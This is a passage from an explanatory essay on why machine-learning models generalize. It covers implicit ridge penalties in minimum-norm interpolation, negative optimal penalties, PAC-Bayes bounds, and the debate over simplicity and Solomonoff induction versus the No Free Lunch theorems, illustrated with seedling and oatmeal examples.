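This is the ridge sum for the slope alone with λ = 1, the value that cross-validation picked, so the prediction for week 4 is again 2.9 centimetres. But this model has no penalty and fits all three heights perfectly. The two learners' predictions differ only in weeks 1 to 3.

If the weekly features equal √μ instead of 1, absorbing a leftover r takes a coefficient of r/√μ, which adds r²/μ to the sum of squared coefficients. The slope is then the ridge estimate with λ = μ, so larger weekly features mean a stronger hidden penalty. *A geometrical viewpoint on the benign overfitting property* (2022) shows more generally that, along the directions in which the inputs vary most, the minimum-norm solution behaves as a ridge estimate, with the total variance of the remaining directions acting as λ.

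Real features are nonzero at more than one training case, so some of the fitted noise leaks into new predictions. Suppose the gardener replaces the three weekly features with q random ones of equal variance and the same total strength. For large q, the leak adds a squared error of roughly Σr²/q. In the seedling example Σr² is 0.40, so with 1,000 random features the typical error from the leak is 0.02 centimetres. With only a handful of features, the leak would make predictions much worse. *Deep learning* (2021), a survey by Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin, describes such solutions as the sum of a simple part that predicts and a "spiky" part that fits the noise.

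The hidden penalty can also be too strong. With μ = 100, the seedling's slope would drop to 11/114 and the prediction for week 4 to 0.4 centimetres, because the minor features would fit the growth as well as the noise. So fitting the noise is harmless only if the signal lies mostly in a few strong features and there are many weak features whose combined strength is modest.

### When the best penalty is zero or negative

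If the gardener adds an explicit ridge penalty λ to this model, the slope behaves as if the total penalty were μ + λ. The best λ is zero if the weak features already supply the right amount of penalty, and negative if they supply too much. For example, if μ is 3 but a total of 1 would predict best, λ should be −2. The ridge formula still returns an answer, but that answer no longer minimises the penalised sum.

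In *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data*, Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020) reported real data sets with many more features than cases on which no positive penalty improved on the minimum-norm solution. They showed that the best penalty can be negative, and also proved this for a simple "spiked" model of the inputs, in which a few directions vary far more than the rest. *Getting Better from Worse* (2020) says to expect this when most of the signal comes from a small group of high-variance features and a large group of low-variance ones acts as the penalty.

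Later work has developed a theory of this observation and shown its limits. *On the Optimal Weighted $\ell_2$ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* (2020) derived the precise prediction error for very large problems and also found that the best penalty can be negative. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) analyzes how the best penalty depends on the strength of the signal, the correlations between features and the ratio of features to cases. *Shrinkage to Infinity* (2025) repeated one of the 2020 experiments and multiplied the minimum-norm coefficients by a constant greater than 1. This did slightly better than the best negative penalty, but on another data set from the 2020 paper, a positive penalty helped and inflating the coefficients did not.

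In these problems, the features and the minimum-norm rule already impose a preference for small coefficients. A negative penalty weakens that preference but does not create one for large coefficients.

### Is a small norm simple?

Researchers mostly agree on these facts but disagree about what explains them. Belkin and colleagues called choosing the smoothest exact fit "a form of Occam's razor", the principle of preferring the simplest explanation. Andrew Gordon Wilson goes further in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, arguing that we should expect this behavior from a flexible model with a soft preference for simple solutions, and that decades-old theory covers it. One of his examples is a 150th-order polynomial with a heavier penalty on higher-order terms. It fits smooth data with a smooth curve and pure noise with a wildly oscillating one.

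The theory he has in mind gives each possible rule h a prior probability P(h). If there are n independent training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ every rule satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/2n).

The bound does not depend on the number of possible rules. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a rule with a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ has a true error at most 0.083 above its training error. For a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ the margin is 0.83, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. A network that has fitted random labels in ten classes has a training error of 0 and a true error of 0.9, so its prior probability was almost certainly below about 2⁻¹¹⁶⁰⁰⁰. The bound can therefore distinguish a network fitted to real labels from one fitted to random labels, which a limit on capacity could not do. Wilson cites a bound of this type that guarantees at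 most 16.6 per cent error on CIFAR10 for a network with millions of weights.

He also doubts that gradient descent is the main reason networks generalize well. In experiments he cites, researchers drew a network's weights at random until they found a set that fitted the data, and the results were competitive with ordinary training. The two-coefficient model shows how this can happen. If we draw both coefficients from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 and keep only the pairs that fit the observation, the predictions at (2, 1) average 4 with a standard deviation of 1.34. Gradient descent from a random start with the same distribution gives the same spread of predictions. The preference for some fits over others comes from the distribution of the weights, and both procedures preserve it.

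Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, object to how newer explanations of benign interpolation use the word "simple". In classical learning theory, if a class of rules cannot fit arbitrary labels, then training error is a good guide to true error for every rule in it. This is a reason to prefer simple classes but not simple rules, since a small class of very intricate rules has the same guarantee. Conversely, the curves sin(αx) have only one parameter, yet the class is too flexible for the guarantee to apply. The newer explanations use "simplicity" to mean a property of a single rule, such as a small norm, and they rely on that name where classical theory had a theorem.

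Their complaint is reasonable for the norm, which depends on the units, as in the examples of the delivery van and the Fahrenheit thermometer. In the two-coefficient example, recording the second input in units half as large changes the minimum-norm prediction at the new point from 4 to 2.9. Zhang and colleagues had found a related problem with handwritten digits. Their minimum-norm solution on raw pixels had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2 per cent. After they transformed the images with wavelets, the norm rose to 390 and the error fell to 0.6 per cent.

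Wilson's bound is harder to dismiss because it applies to individual rules. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that it does so only relative to a prior, and is informative only if the rules that fit the data are probable under that prior. This seems right, since someone who gave half the prior probability to an absurd rule would get an excellent guarantee for it if it fit the data. Still, with a prior fixed in advance, the bound can be used after training to certify that a particular network will do well on more photographs of the same kind. It doesn't explain why photographs suit networks. Wilson's answer is that networks favour rules with short descriptions and real-world data tend to follow such rules, which is a claim about the world as well as about networks.

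Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to fill the gap without endorsing any. One is to assume that the world is simple, which they find too sweeping to explain much. Another is to look at how people collect and organise data, since that process may produce patterns that are easy to find. A third is to study one domain at a time, as Batterman and Woodward do when they argue that networks succeed on images because images contain particular statistical correlations that networks can exploit. This last approach looks the most promising, because researchers can measure such correlations and check whether a network uses them, and because it allows the answer to differ between domains. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite work by Teney and others in which networks' usual preference suits image classification but not tabular data.

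### Networks that learn their features

The linear examples all depend on features that somebody chose, whereas neural networks adjust their features during training. *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (Shang, Wakayama and colleagues, 2026) analyses this adjustment for a network with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent with added random noise. It idealises the network as a probability distribution over hidden units and studies where training ends up in the long run.

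In their simplest problem, the input is a list of d normally distributed numbers, and the output is a weighted sum of them passed through a fixed curve. The learner doesn't know the weights. If the noise in training is low, the hidden units cluster around the right weights, and with N examples the squared error is of order d/N, up to logarithmic factors. Ridge regression on fixed random features has an error of at least order dᵏ/N, where k depends on the curve and is typically 2 if the curve is symmetric about zero. With d = 100 and k = 2, ridge regression needs roughly 100 times as many examples.

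Training also produces an implicit penalty. Given the learned features, the network's output layer minimises the squared error plus a term that behaves much like the ridge penalty. The algorithm's explicit penalty instead discourages the hidden units from clustering, but at low noise they cluster anyway.

Shang and colleagues argue that their results do not contradict the No Free Lunch theorem. They claim success only for certain structured problems, which they call "inexpensive lunches". In these problems, the process that generates the data already contains the structure, and the algorithm uses some of its examples to find it. They are right that this is consistent with the theorem, because the network's advantage comes from being built out of weighted sums when the target depends on one. The main theorems also require the network's units to use the same curve as the target, and the paper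 gives counterexamples in which training fails because the curves differ. The paper also remarks that problems in science and engineering usually have some such low-dimensional structure, which is a plausible assumption but not one the theorems establish.

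## A preference for short programs

Each preference so far has suited some problems and failed on others. Some researchers think that a preference for the rule that the shortest computer program can produce suits nearly every problem people meet in practice.

Their case starts from the example in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, by Aram Ebtekar, Marcus Hutter and Danica Sutherland, in which a function on the numbers 0 to 18 sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The identity, f(x) = x, fits and predicts 0 at input 0. The cubic

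x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9

also fits, and it predicts 9. (The arithmetic wraps round at 19, as hours do at 12.)

Each function belongs to a class of 361, so class size does not decide between them. A preference for low degree would favour the identity, but that preference fails badly on the rule "round down to the nearest ten", which most people would call simple.

Learning theory does not favour small coefficients either. A standard guarantee for linear models covers all coefficient vectors of length at most 1. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland show that it is equally tight for all vectors within distance 1 of any other point fixed in advance, such as (50, −30).

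### Program length as a prior

The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints them, in a fixed programming language. A program can print a million ones with a short loop. A program that prints the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly has to contain them, which takes about a million bits. Most data are like the coin tosses, because at most one in 1,024 strings of a given length has a program 11 or more bits shorter than the string.

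Ray Solomonoff turned program length into a prior in 1964. Each program gets a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length, so every extra bit halves the weight. The probability of a data sequence is the total weight of all programs whose output begins with that sequence. This is also the chance of getting the sequence by choosing each bit of a program with a coin toss and then running the program.

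In an ordinary programming language, a program for the cubic must include the coefficients −4, −6 and 9. Each is one of 19 possible values, so together they take about 13 bits, and the cubic gets roughly 1/7,000 of the identity's weight. Many other functions that fit the three data points have no pattern, so a program can only list their values one by one. Together, these functions give equal weight to each of the 19 possible answers at input 0.

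A very limited language makes the whole prior easy to calculate. Goldblum and colleagues use one in which a program is a block of zeros and ones, and the machine repeats the block until it fills the space. Suppose the gardener lists the eight kinds of oatmeal in order, with the two untried kinds last, and writes 0 for a bad bowl. The programs are blocks of one to eight digits. Six bad bowls rule out most of them, and the remaining programs give the probabilities in the last column.

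| Verdict on the two untried kinds | Uniform prior over functions | Uniform prior over the proportion of tasty kinds | Repeating blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither is tasty | 25% | 78% | 98.1% |
| Only the odourless one is tasty | 25% | 10% | 1.2% |
| Only the reeking one is tasty | 25% | 10% | 0.4% |
| Both are tasty | 25% | 3% | 0.4% |

The block "0" and all longer blocks of zeros predict two more bad bowls. Only blocks of at least seven verdicts can predict a good bowl, and they have little weight.

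### Why nobody can compute it

In a full programming language, the same calculation is impossible. To find the shortest program that prints some data, one has to know what every shorter program does, and some of those never stop. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general procedure can tell which ones. Running the programs and waiting doesn't solve the problem, because even a small program can run for a very long time before it stops. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, needs only five internal states to run for 47,176,870 steps and then stop. Some machines with six states stop only after a number of steps too large to write out.

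One can run all programs in parallel and add up the weights of those that have so far printed the data. This estimate can only rise towards the true value, but nobody knows how large the remaining gap is. A prediction is a ratio of two such estimates, so it can rise or fall as they improve.

A better approximation cannot fully solve the problem, as an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows. *Solomonoff induction*, a 2026 chapter by Tom Sterkenburg, presents a simplified version. Suppose a program predicts whether each morning's oatmeal will be tasty, and the cook has a copy of the program. If it gives "tasty" a probability of at least one half, the cook serves a bad bowl, and otherwise a good one. The program therefore never gives the true outcome a probability above one half. Yet the cook follows a fixed, computable rule, and anyone who knew it would predict every bowl correctly.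 The same argument applies to any predictor that a computer can run, so each one fails on some pattern that a computer can produce.

### A free lunch on structured problems

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, replace the No Free Lunch theorem's even average over target functions with Solomonoff's prior. They first show that a free lunch then exists. For yes-or-no labels, when there are enough inputs and the learner sees all but a fixed number of them, some algorithm has an expected error below 1/2.

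The proof uses the function that answers "yes" everywhere. Its program is short, so it keeps a fixed share of the prior however many inputs there are. A function that answers "yes" on all the training inputs and "no" on an unseen one needs a program that encodes where the exception is. This takes more bits as the number of inputs grows, so the function's share shrinks towards zero. After a long run of "yes", another "yes" is therefore the better prediction. Lattimore and Hutter call the result "extremely weak" because the advantage over chance may be tiny.

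Their second result is more useful. It concerns an algorithm that picks the simplest function consistent with the training data, where "simplest" means most probable under Solomonoff's prior. If the training inputs are a small random sample from a large set, the algorithm's error on the other inputs is at most about

2 × (complexity of the target function) / (number of training cases).

Suppose there are a million inputs and 100,000 of them are training cases. If a 1,000-bit program computes the target, the error is at most about 2 per cent. If the labels are coin tosses, the shortest program that computes them is about a million bits long, and the bound rises to about 2,000 per cent, which guarantees nothing. Unlike the first result, this bound does not assume that targets come from any particular distribution.

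It has several other conditions:

- The set of inputs is finite, and the labels contain no noise.
- The target's complexity must be small compared with the number of training cases. The bound also contains constants of 100 to 500 bits each, which hardly matter with a million inputs but make it useless for eight bowls of oatmeal.
- No computer can run the algorithm, because it needs Solomonoff's prior.
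- The training inputs must be a random sample.

The last condition is easy to overlook. Lattimore and Hutter take the 16 four-digit binary numbers and label each with its first digit. If the learner sees the first eight numbers, every label is 0, so the simplest rule that fits is "always 0", which is wrong for the other eight. If coin flips determine which numbers the learner sees, the simplest rule that fits is probably the right one. With only 16 inputs, the choice of language could change this result, so the example is just an illustration. The gardener's weeks 1 to 3 are not a random sample either, so a preference for short programs offers no guarantee about week 4.

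### Are real data compressible?

A preference for short programs helps only if real targets have short programs. Goldblum and colleagues argue that real targets do, and that neural networks have the same preference. They conclude that the No Free Lunch theorems should play no part in deciding how to build models.

They first compressed a large collection of product reviews and a collection of recorded speech with an ordinary file compressor. Counting the decompression program, the reviews came to 393 megabytes and the speech to 8.36 gigabytes. If the data had been uniformly random, the chance of compressing the reviews that far would have been below 1 in 10 to the power of 1.29 billion. After random shuffling, the reviews took 837 megabytes and the speech 9.69 gigabytes.

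Prediction depends on the labels, which they compressed using trained networks. If a network gives the correct label a probability of 90 per cent, recording that label takes about 0.15 bits. The total also includes the bits that describe the network's weights and about 2.5 kilobytes of program code. For most of the data sets they tried, including photographs and tables about airline delays and advertising clicks, this total was well below the number of bits needed to list the labels directly.

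They also turned the rows of such tables into small images, one pixel per column, and gave them to a network designed for photographs. It predicted well, even though neighbouring pixels were unrelated. A guarantee on its test error, based only on how far the trained network could be compressed, came close to the actual error.

The tiny probabilities only rule out uniformly random data. Nobody thought real data were uniformly random, and almost any regularity in the data would have been enough to rule that out. The results on tabular data are better evidence, because one network compressed the labels of problems it was not designed for. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove a claim about the distribution of all real data sets.

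To test the networks' own preferences, the researchers used two language models, programs that predict the next piece of a text. GPT-3, from 2020, gave number sequences exponentially lower probability as the formulas behind them grew longer. One such formula is (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The preference for shorter formulas could come from the training text, so they also tested GPT-2, its 2019 predecessor, before any training. They generated 100,000 sequences of 100 zeros and ones from each version and measured the sequences' complexity in the language of repeating blocks.

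| Source of the sequences | Average complexity |
|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 98.36 |
| GPT-2, untrained (three sizes) | 97.99 to 98.00 |
| GPT-2, trained, smallest | 60.81 |
| GPT-2, trained, medium | 48.41 |
| GPT-2, trained, largest | 46.34 |

With so many samples, the difference between the untrained networks and coin tosses is certainly real, but it is about a third of a bit out of 98 bits. On this test, nearly all of the preference for simple sequences comes from training.

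Later work gives stronger evidence of a preference for simple functions in another type of untrained network. *Solomonoff induction* reports that Mingard and others (2025) took simple networks that compute yes-or-no functions like the oatmeal table, drew their weights at random, and recorded how often each function came up. The frequency roughly halved with every extra bit of complexity, measured by a file-compression method, and hardly depended on how they drew the weights. A 2024 proof by Buzaglo and others suggests that one reason is that in a wide network, unusually many settings of the weights compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. Other researchers have trained networks on the output of random programs, and these networks then predict new sequences somewhat as Solomonoff's method would. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland comment that such training data can't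 be the whole explanation, because by the No Free Lunch theorem the data don't determine how the network behaves on unseen inputs.

### Simple in which language?

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Suppose a second machine repeats blocks as before, then flips each of the last two of the eight verdicts. On this machine the block "0" prints six bad bowls followed by two good ones. The prior based on its programs favours short programs just as strictly as the first machine's prior, but after six bad bowls it gives a probability of 98.1 per cent that both remaining bowls are tasty and 0.4 per cent that neither is.

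Which machine seems contrived depends on which one we are used to. We describe the second as the first plus an extra step, but someone who grew up with the second would describe the first as the second plus a step that undoes the reversal. More generally, for any prior, one can design a code in which an outcome of probability p has a description of about log₂(1/p) bits. The most probable outcomes then have the shortest descriptions, so every prior is a preference for simplicity in some language. Sterkenburg and colleagues therefore count the choice of language as part of the inductive bias.

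The standard defence is the invariance theorem. A program written in one general-purpose language can run in another with an interpreter of fixed length, so a sequence's Kolmogorov complexities in the two languages differ by at most a constant. An interpreter of a few hundred bits would be negligible for a sequence of a million bowls, but it would determine the result for eight. *Solomonoff induction* adds that the complexities per symbol converge if one fixes two languages and then considers longer and longer sequences, but if one fixes the sequence first, one can choose languages that make the difference as large as one likes.

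Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity plays any role in Solomonoff's theory. The predictor is reliable because it gives some weight to every candidate in a huge class, so no amount of data can eliminate the right one. Other ways of assigning the weights produce the same family of predictors without using program length. He also rejects Solomonoff's method as a "gold standard" that practical learners should approximate. Any learner that a computer can run counts as an approximation in some programming language, and none has the universal reliability that made the standard attractive. The advice to approximate it then amounts to including as many hypotheses as possible.

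Sterkenburg has a good case against the grand claim, but it doesn't rule out the smaller claim that networks favour functions a common compression method can shorten, and that real data tend to be of this kind. He calls the finding of Mingard and others interesting and possibly significant, but only as a starting point. The next step would be to find out for which data the preference fails.

### Measuring length from what the learner knows

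Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland accept that no language is simplest in any absolute sense. They also reject the argument that a preference for simplicity is right because it has worked so far, since success on past problems can't justify the preference on the next one without a further assumption. They propose measuring program length from the learner's own position, so that anything the learner can already look up adds nothing to the length.

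They illustrate this with the text of *Hamlet*. To produce it, someone starting from nothing needs the whole play or a compressed copy, someone with an internet connection needs one short command, and someone who knows the play by heart needs only its title. In the theory, a program can consult a store q that contains all the learner's information, and the prior weights programs by the length of what remains to be written. If the learner has a more convenient programming language, that language is also part of the learner's situation, because the store contains its interpreter and a program can call it with a short reference.

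The guarantee uses logarithmic loss, which is log₂(1/p) bits when a forecaster gave probability p to the event that happened. Suppose a predictor averages many forecasters and gives one of them a starting weight of w. The average assigns the data at least w times the probability that this forecaster does, so its total loss is at most log₂(1/w) bits higher than the forecaster's. If the forecaster's program is 20 bits long, the extra loss is at most 20 bits over the whole sequence, or an average of 0.02 bits a morning over 1,000 mornings.

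The new theorem replaces the length of the rival's program with the useful information in it:

loss of the universal predictor − loss of the rival ≤ information in the rival's program about the data that is not already in q, plus a constant.

A rival whose program already contains next year's oatmeal diary can predict much better. Adding a million random digits to a rival's program makes it very long but doesn't improve its predictions. The bound holds for every possible sequence, so it doesn't assume that the world is simple.

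A companion theorem shows that a short program cannot create information about the data, even with random numbers. On average, the predictors it generates contain no more such information than the program's length plus a constant. An engineer therefore can't write a much better predictor unless she knows something that is not in the store. The same argument favors the identity over the cubic. A short program can settle on the identity after the first data point, which maps 4 to 4. To pick out the cubic that early, a program would have to contain the other two data points in some form.

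The argument still rests on several assumptions:

- **Logarithmic loss.** With zero-one loss the guarantee fails. A cook who always serves the opposite of the prediction makes the universal predictor wrong every morning, while either "always tasty" or "always bad" is right at least half the time. The cook would have to compute the uncomputable, so this sequence may never occur in nature, but a proof can't ignore it. The strict No Free Lunch theorem is about exactly this loss.
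- **Unlimited computing.** The predictor remains uncomputable, and any runnable approximation can lose without limit to some rival that needs about as much computing time.
- **Computable people.** The claim about engineers assumes that everything physical, including a brain, follows some computable process.
- **A reference computer.** The constants in the theorems depend on a basic machine. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland expect people to agree on one that keeps them small.

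The learner also has to decide how to use its past observations. Suppose its record contains only bad bowls. If the learner treats the record as the beginning of the sequence it is predicting, the probability it assigns to a good bowl tomorrow falls towards zero as the record grows. If it puts the record in the store and starts a new sequence, that probability never falls below a fixed level, however long the record is. The first approach minimises the total loss over a lifetime, and the second limits the loss in each new episode.

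The proposal handles the choice of language better than earlier versions did, because a learner can predict only from its own position. But it no longer guarantees good predictions, only that nobody with the same information could do much better. This guarantee resembles Schurz's defence of following the most successful methods. Sterkenburg's complaint about approximations still applies, since the theorem doesn't cover any learner that anyone can run.

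### Program length and coefficient size

Ridge regression also weights its hypotheses before any data arrive, and these weights can be expressed in bits. For the gardener's seedling, λ = 1 meant a normal prior on the slope with a standard deviation of half a centimetre a week. Under this prior, the penalty for a slope of 2 is 11.5 bits larger than for a slope of 0, while the penalty for the ridge estimate, 1.8667, is only 10.1 bits larger. Program length ranks the two slopes in the opposite order, because a program can write "2" in a few bits but needs about 13 extra bits for the four decimal places.

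The two preferences also react differently to a change of units. If a slope goes from 2 to 2,000, its ridge penalty grows a million-fold, whereas a program needs only the extra instruction "multiply by 1,000". The ridge penalty also doesn't depend on how complicated the features are, so the contrived rule 2w + (w − 1)(w − 2)(w − 3) had a small penalty once the gardener made it a feature. A program has to include the whole formula, unless the language already contains it. However, ridge needs only a few lines of arithmetic, while Solomonoff's prior cannot be computed.

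A penalty on a coefficient can still act as a preference for simpler models. Goldblum and colleagues combined a small image network, GoogLeNet, with a large one, ViT. They added c times the large network's output to (1 − c) times the small network's output, with a ridge penalty on c. The table gives the percentage of test photographs that each classified correctly.

| Data set | Small network | Large network | Combination |
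|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.8 | 72.0 | 93.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.2 | 48.1 | 72.0 |
| ImageNet | 69.8 | 81.1 | 81.1 |

The combination nearly matches the better network on each data set, though it is three points worse on CIFAR-100. The penalty was very weak, so the choice probably depended mostly on the training data.

In a network that can run general computations, the two preferences may be closer than they are in a linear model. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that keeping a network's weights small is already a very strong preference for short programs. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland discuss a similar result that, under certain assumptions, links one measure of weight size to the smallest circuit that computes the same function. They note that it is not yet clear whether the training methods people use minimise that measure.
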